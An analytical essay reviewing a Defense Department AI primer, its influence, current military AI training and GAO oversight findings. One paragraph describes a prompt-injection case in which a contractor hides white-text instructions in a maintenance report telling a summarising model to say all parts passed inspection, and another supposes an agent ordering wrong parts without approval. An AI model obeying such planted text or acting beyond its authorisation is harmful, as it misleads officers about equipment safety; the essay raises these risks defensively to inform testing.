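*Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, similarly holds that the real test of innovation is integration, not invention. *Building the Tech Coalition*, also from CSET, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps integrated the Maven Smart System, software that helps soldiers find and choose targets. The corps developed the system through repeated exercises, which began with basic simulations and ended with units firing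 live rounds at practice targets. The soldiers practiced the whole process, including checking that targets were lawful and assigning them to units. The corps's approach is a good example of Allen's advice, though it can't show how much worse the corps would have done without the exercises.

Operators can also make a good model useless by refusing to use it. In at least one DARPA test of AI assistants in fighter jets, a pilot switched the assistant off before it could help, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

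### Seven questions for a language model

Allen gives developers and program managers seven questions for the start of a project. The questions work well for an office that trains its own vehicle classifier, but they are harder to apply for a logistics officer who uses a vendor's language model to summarize contractors' maintenance reports. The vendor has already trained the model, and the officer may not be able to find out what data it used.

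| Allen's question, shortened | What it means for the logistics officer |
|---|---|
| How much relevant training data do we have, and how can we get more? | Mostly irrelevant, but the officer needs some past reports for a test. |
| How accurate and consistent is the data? | Still useful for the reports that the model will summarize. |
| Is the data labeled, and if not, how hard would labeling be? | Somebody has to mark the errors in a sample of summaries. |
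| Does labeling need experts? | Still useful: a mechanic may see an error that a clerk would miss. |
| Does the training data represent the conditions of use, and how will this change? | The officer can ask this about the test reports, but probably not about the vendor's data. |
| What changes in the data could make the system worse after deployment? | Still useful, but the vendor may also change the model. |
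| Do we have a realistic simulator? | Unnecessary for summaries, but important if the model can place orders. |

With these changes, the questions help the officer design a test. But the primer presents them as questions about building a system, so readers would have to work out the changes themselves. The questions also leave out risks the officer needs to know about, so Allen's claim to cover everything the vast majority of leaders need to know no longer holds for leaders who use language models this way.

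One such risk is that a language model can invent facts, such as a part number that looks right but appears in none of the reports. Suppose the officer handles 200 reports a week, the model saves six minutes on each, and one summary in 50 contains an invented fact. The model then saves 20 hours a week but produces four false summaries. If checking each summary against its report takes five minutes, the saving falls to about three hours and 20 minutes. Allen's advice to choose a measure first helps here, provided the measure includes checking time.

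Another risk is that a document can contain instructions to the model. A contractor could put a line in white text on a white page telling the model to report that all parts passed inspection. The officer would not see it, but the model receives the report and the officer's request together as text, and may follow the contractor's line. Testing on honest reports would not reveal this weakness, so the officer should also test some reports with planted instructions. The officer should not rely on a summary alone to decide whether a part is safe.

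Errors have greater consequences when the model is an agent that can send messages or order parts. Allen uses the word "agent" only for programs that learn by reinforcement, and his questions don't cover what a system may do without permission. The Decoder reports that, after the news about its target databases, the Pentagon announced an initiative to use agents. A false part number in a summary may mislead one reader, but an agent could order 500 of the wrong part before anyone reads the summary. The logistics officer should decide in advance which orders need a person's approval, and first test the agent on a copy of the ordering system that can't reach a real supplier.

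## What can be shown about the primer's influence

The gaps in Allen's account matter more if many people relied on it. The primer could have influenced the DoD in four ways: officials could have pointed people to it, courses or policies could have drawn on it, readers could have learned from it, and leaders could have made different decisions because of it. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a link to the primer doesn't show that anyone read it, and a leader could understand all 20 pages and still make the same decision. There is fairly good evidence that officials pointed people to the primer, and a little that other writers used it. There is almost no evidence on whether readers learned from it or leaders changed their decisions because of it.

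### Listings and citations

The CDAO seems to have still recommended the primer about three years after the JAIC published it. *References*, an unofficial copy of a CDAO web page, lists the primer as one of five items under "AI Education and Training Tools", along with the DoD's 2020 education strategy and two items from the Naval War College. The newest entries on the page date from May 2023, a year after Allen left the department. The copy's dates are unreliable (it puts the JAIC's first international AI dialogue in September 2021, eight months after the second). But nobody had an obvious reason to add an old guide to the list, so the entry is probably genuine.

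By mid-2026 the primer was missing from two CDAO web pages, *Resources* and *Workforce Training*. Its absence from *Resources* means little, because the oldest dated items there are from May 2023. Its absence from *Workforce Training* is better evidence that the office had moved on to other training material. That page still links to the 2020 education strategy, so the primer's age alone does not explain why it is missing. The other links lead to the Air Force's Digital University and to MIT Horizon, an online learning platform from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

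Some people who write about military AI also drew on the primer or responded to it. In 2020, Ilachinski objected to Allen's claim about what leaders need to know. Johnson (2022), of the Naval Postgraduate School, credited Allen with the definition of "handcrafted knowledge systems" in slides for a talk at an AI safety workshop.

Johnson seems to have taken little else from Allen. She defines AI in Melanie Mitchell's words rather than the DoD's. She also lists deep learning alongside supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, whereas Allen treats it as a kind of algorithm rather than another family of machine learning. Because the idea of handcrafted knowledge came from DARPA, her footnote is the only sign that she got the term from Allen. Other writers may have taken it from him without citing him, or from Launchbury without reading the primer.

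There are probably more citations in theses, reading lists and briefings, which are hard to search. How many people read the primer is unknown.

### The 2020 education strategy

The DoD issued its AI Education Strategy in September 2020, five months after the primer. Congress had required it in Section 256 of the defense authorization act for 2020. The strategy divides the workforce into six groups by what they do with AI, and gives priority to senior leaders, whom it labels "Lead AI". It also describes a pilot for 84 people who buy systems or set the requirements for them. Allen was writing for much the same people, which suggests that his primer may have shaped the strategy but doesn't show that it did.

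The order of events counts against the primer having influenced the strategy. The act became law in December 2019, four months before the primer came out, and the Defense Innovation Board had already called for a strategy in several tiers, so the DoD would have had to write such a strategy even without the primer. The strategy does not mention the primer. Its drafters may still have read it, since Allen worked at the department's central AI office, but the aims the two documents share don't show that they did.

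A copied mistake would be much better evidence of the primer's influence. A course that repeated Allen's wrong figure for AlphaGo, one game every 19 seconds, would almost certainly have taken the figure from him, directly or through someone else.

Shared wording is less reliable evidence of influence. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*, a report on the DoD's use of AI. The report defines AI in nearly the same words as Allen, but it credits the definition to the DoD and includes the examples that Allen left out, so the wording evidently comes from the department and not from him.

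The strategy also left little need for a guide like Allen's, because the DoD planned to take teaching material from industry except on matters unique to the department. Most of what Allen explains, such as supervised learning, is not unique to the department.

The department later got much of its basic teaching from an outside source, a university. In August 2022 the CDAO tried out material in an introductory course for about 1,200 people, according to Defense and Munitions' *Chief Digital Artificial Intelligence Office launches Digital On-Demand learning platform*. In November 2023 it opened MIT's online library to military and civilian staff, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon teams with MIT on artificial intelligence big data education* (2023). Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, wanted the library to give staff a baseline understanding of AI, as Allen's 20-page primer had tried to do,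 and of other new technologies.

### What the DoD teaches now

When Allen wrote, few of his readers would operate an AI system themselves. That changed with GenAI.mil, the DoD's platform for language models, which opened in December 2025 and had more than 1.6 million users by June 2026. It gives users Google's Gemini, ChatGPT and xAI's tools on a secure network, according to *Smarter Tools Smarter Force*, an article from the National Guard Association of the United States. The DoD also offers free training to anyone with an account, from a supply clerk to a general. A clerk needs to know how to use a language model and check its answers more than how to manage an AI project.

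How much training people get still depends on where they serve. Officials at the National Guard Bureau told NGAUS that they have a vision for AI literacy, but the states do the training. The Marine Corps's AI lead argues in MeriTalk that the further spread of GenAI.mil depends less on technology than on training, leadership and showing people how the tools can improve their daily work.

The Marine Corps has gone furthest toward teaching everybody. *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026), an order signed on 8 May, requires all active-duty and reserve Marines, officers and enlisted, to finish an online course by 31 December 2026. The course should take about 45 minutes, and Marines have to take it only once. Those who join later have 12 months after their entry-level training to finish it. The Corps encourages but does not require its civilian staff to take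 it.

The Corps's lesson takes forty-five minutes, roughly what a quick reader might need for Allen's 20-page primer. But the Corps asks privates and generals to take the same lesson, while Allen wrote for managers, officers and executives, and nobody had to read his primer.

The Marine course also differs from Allen's primer in content. It introduces AI concepts and uses, emphasizing "awareness rather than technical expertise", and includes practice on GenAI.mil or a commercial language model. Allen offers no practice but teaches readers what to ask about a project's data. Practice in writing prompts may not help a Marine question a vendor about a vehicle classifier, and Allen's readers may never have seen a language model produce a false part number.

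Allen and the Corps also assume that their audiences lack different things. Allen assumed that his readers were already convinced of AI's importance and needed to understand it, which suits an official who is about to spend money on AI. The Corps wants Marines to leave the course informed about the risks and with an "intrinsic motivation" to keep experimenting with AI tools, so that they work faster. That goal makes more sense for someone who has a free tool and never opens it, but the course could meet it without making anyone better at spotting a wrong answer.

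The order does not mention the primer. The Corps plans intermediate and advanced courses for fiscal year 2027, and these might be closer to Allen's subject.

### Whether readers learned anything

The Corps records who finishes its course, but there is no known record of who has read the primer and no known test of its readers. Shanahan's endorsement doesn't show who read it or what they learned.

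After the CDAO's 2022 pilot, 91% of participants said the material had broadened their understanding of AI, and 97% found it relevant to their role. These answers are encouraging, but they prove little about the primer's influence. They concern a different course, and people can feel that they understand AI better and still misjudge a system.

The DoD could test the primer fairly and cheaply by giving it to 100 program managers chosen at random from a group of 200. All 200 would then see the same sales pitch for a satellite classifier that is "95% accurate". The pitch would mention that the managers' units serve in the Arctic, but not that every test image came from a desert. If 60 of the readers asked about the test images and only 30 of the others did, the primer would have taught something useful.

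Such a test matters because a little knowledge of AI might make people too trusting. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this idea on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practiced on five aircraft and learned each time whether they were right. Then they judged ten more, with some or all of the identifying features hidden, in seven or ten seconds each.

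After most of these ten answers, a participant received advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was correct. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained for these conditions or as still in testing and training.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI using a short quiz, how much the person had heard about AI, and their experience with programming and AI applications. By their estimate, people with the lowest scores switched their answers after 20% of the AI's suggestions. This rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI and think they understand it, but don't know enough to see its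 limits.

If this is right, the primer could do some harm, because 20 pages take a beginner to roughly the level where people deferred most. But there are several reasons not to conclude this yet:

- Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background and did not assign it. People who know more about AI also differ in other ways, and statistical controls for age, education and so on may not remove all of these differences.
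- The participants came from the general public. A program manager with months to examine a system is in a very different position from someone with seven seconds to identify an aircraft.
- Switching is not always a mistake, because some of the advice was correct. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI made better use of the algorithm's advice. The share of their switches that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

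The fall at the top of the scale may also be smaller than it looks from the headline numbers. Horowitz and Kahn's published coefficients give 16% only for a perfect score of 1, but the highest score anyone reached was 0.86. For that score, the same formula gives about 19%, hardly below the starting point. The decline is still probably real, since the raw averages also fell among people with higher scores.

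The kind of background seems to matter too. The estimated rate of switching rose most with familiarity, or how much people had heard about AI from the news, friends and other sources. It went from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%. With knowledge, measured by the quiz, it rose from 22% to 25%, then fell to 16%. This is good news for Allen, who mostly teaches how AI works, but only mildly so, because the quiz had two questions and just 25 of 9,016 people got both completely right.

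Participants switched only about 1.7 percentage points more often when told that the algorithm had been extensively tested and trained for these conditions than when told that it was still being tested. I find this result more useful for judging what a primer should do. Allen's readers ought to be better at distinguishing between such systems, because he tells them that a system's training data must match the conditions in which they will use it, but whether they are is unknown.

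### Whether decisions changed

No publicly known document connects a changed decision to the primer. Such a document would be the clearest evidence of influence. An example would be a memo in which a program office cited Allen when rejecting a classifier because its training images came from the wrong climate.

A change across many programs would be easier to notice but harder to attribute to Allen. According to the GAO, the DoD ordered the use of metrics to assess how new AI affects missions in its January 2026 AI strategy. This resembles Allen's advice to start with a performance measure, but managers have given similar advice about many technologies.

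The DoD would also find it hard to study the effects of its AI teaching as a whole. In *Actions Needed to Improve DOD's Workforce Management* (2023), the GAO found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. It had defined the kinds of work involved, but had not made anyone responsible for marking the relevant jobs in its personnel systems. Without those marks, the DoD can't easily compare AI projects whose staff have had training with projects whose staff have not. (The finding concerns people who work on AI, so it says less about the generals and executives who were also Allen's readers.)

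The GAO recommended that the DoD assign responsibility for identifying its AI workforce, set a timeline, and make its personnel plans consistent. In September 2025, the GAO listed the first two recommendations as open and the third as partly addressed. The DoD had planned to mark the jobs by September 2026 and finish assigning responsibility by the end of March 2027, but said it needed more money. In its October 2026 report, the GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the DoD to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. Those on the AI workforce were still open in May 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

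For the 2026 report, the GAO also surveyed ten parts of the DoD about one AI project each. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use, and four said their offices had not identified operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Five years before the survey, Allen had warned that a model's performance tends to decline after deployment. The answers suggest that neither his warning nor any like it had reached everyone who needed it. But ten projects can't represent the 378 that the DoD had counted by February 2026, and the survey can't show whether the respondents had read the primer.

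Better knowledge would not have been enough in every case. An official who learned from Allen to worry about monitoring might have wanted expert help, but the CDAO division for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The Air Force also complained, in its answer to the GAO's survey, that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms, so an Air Force manager who asked a vendor Allen's question about training data might get no answer.
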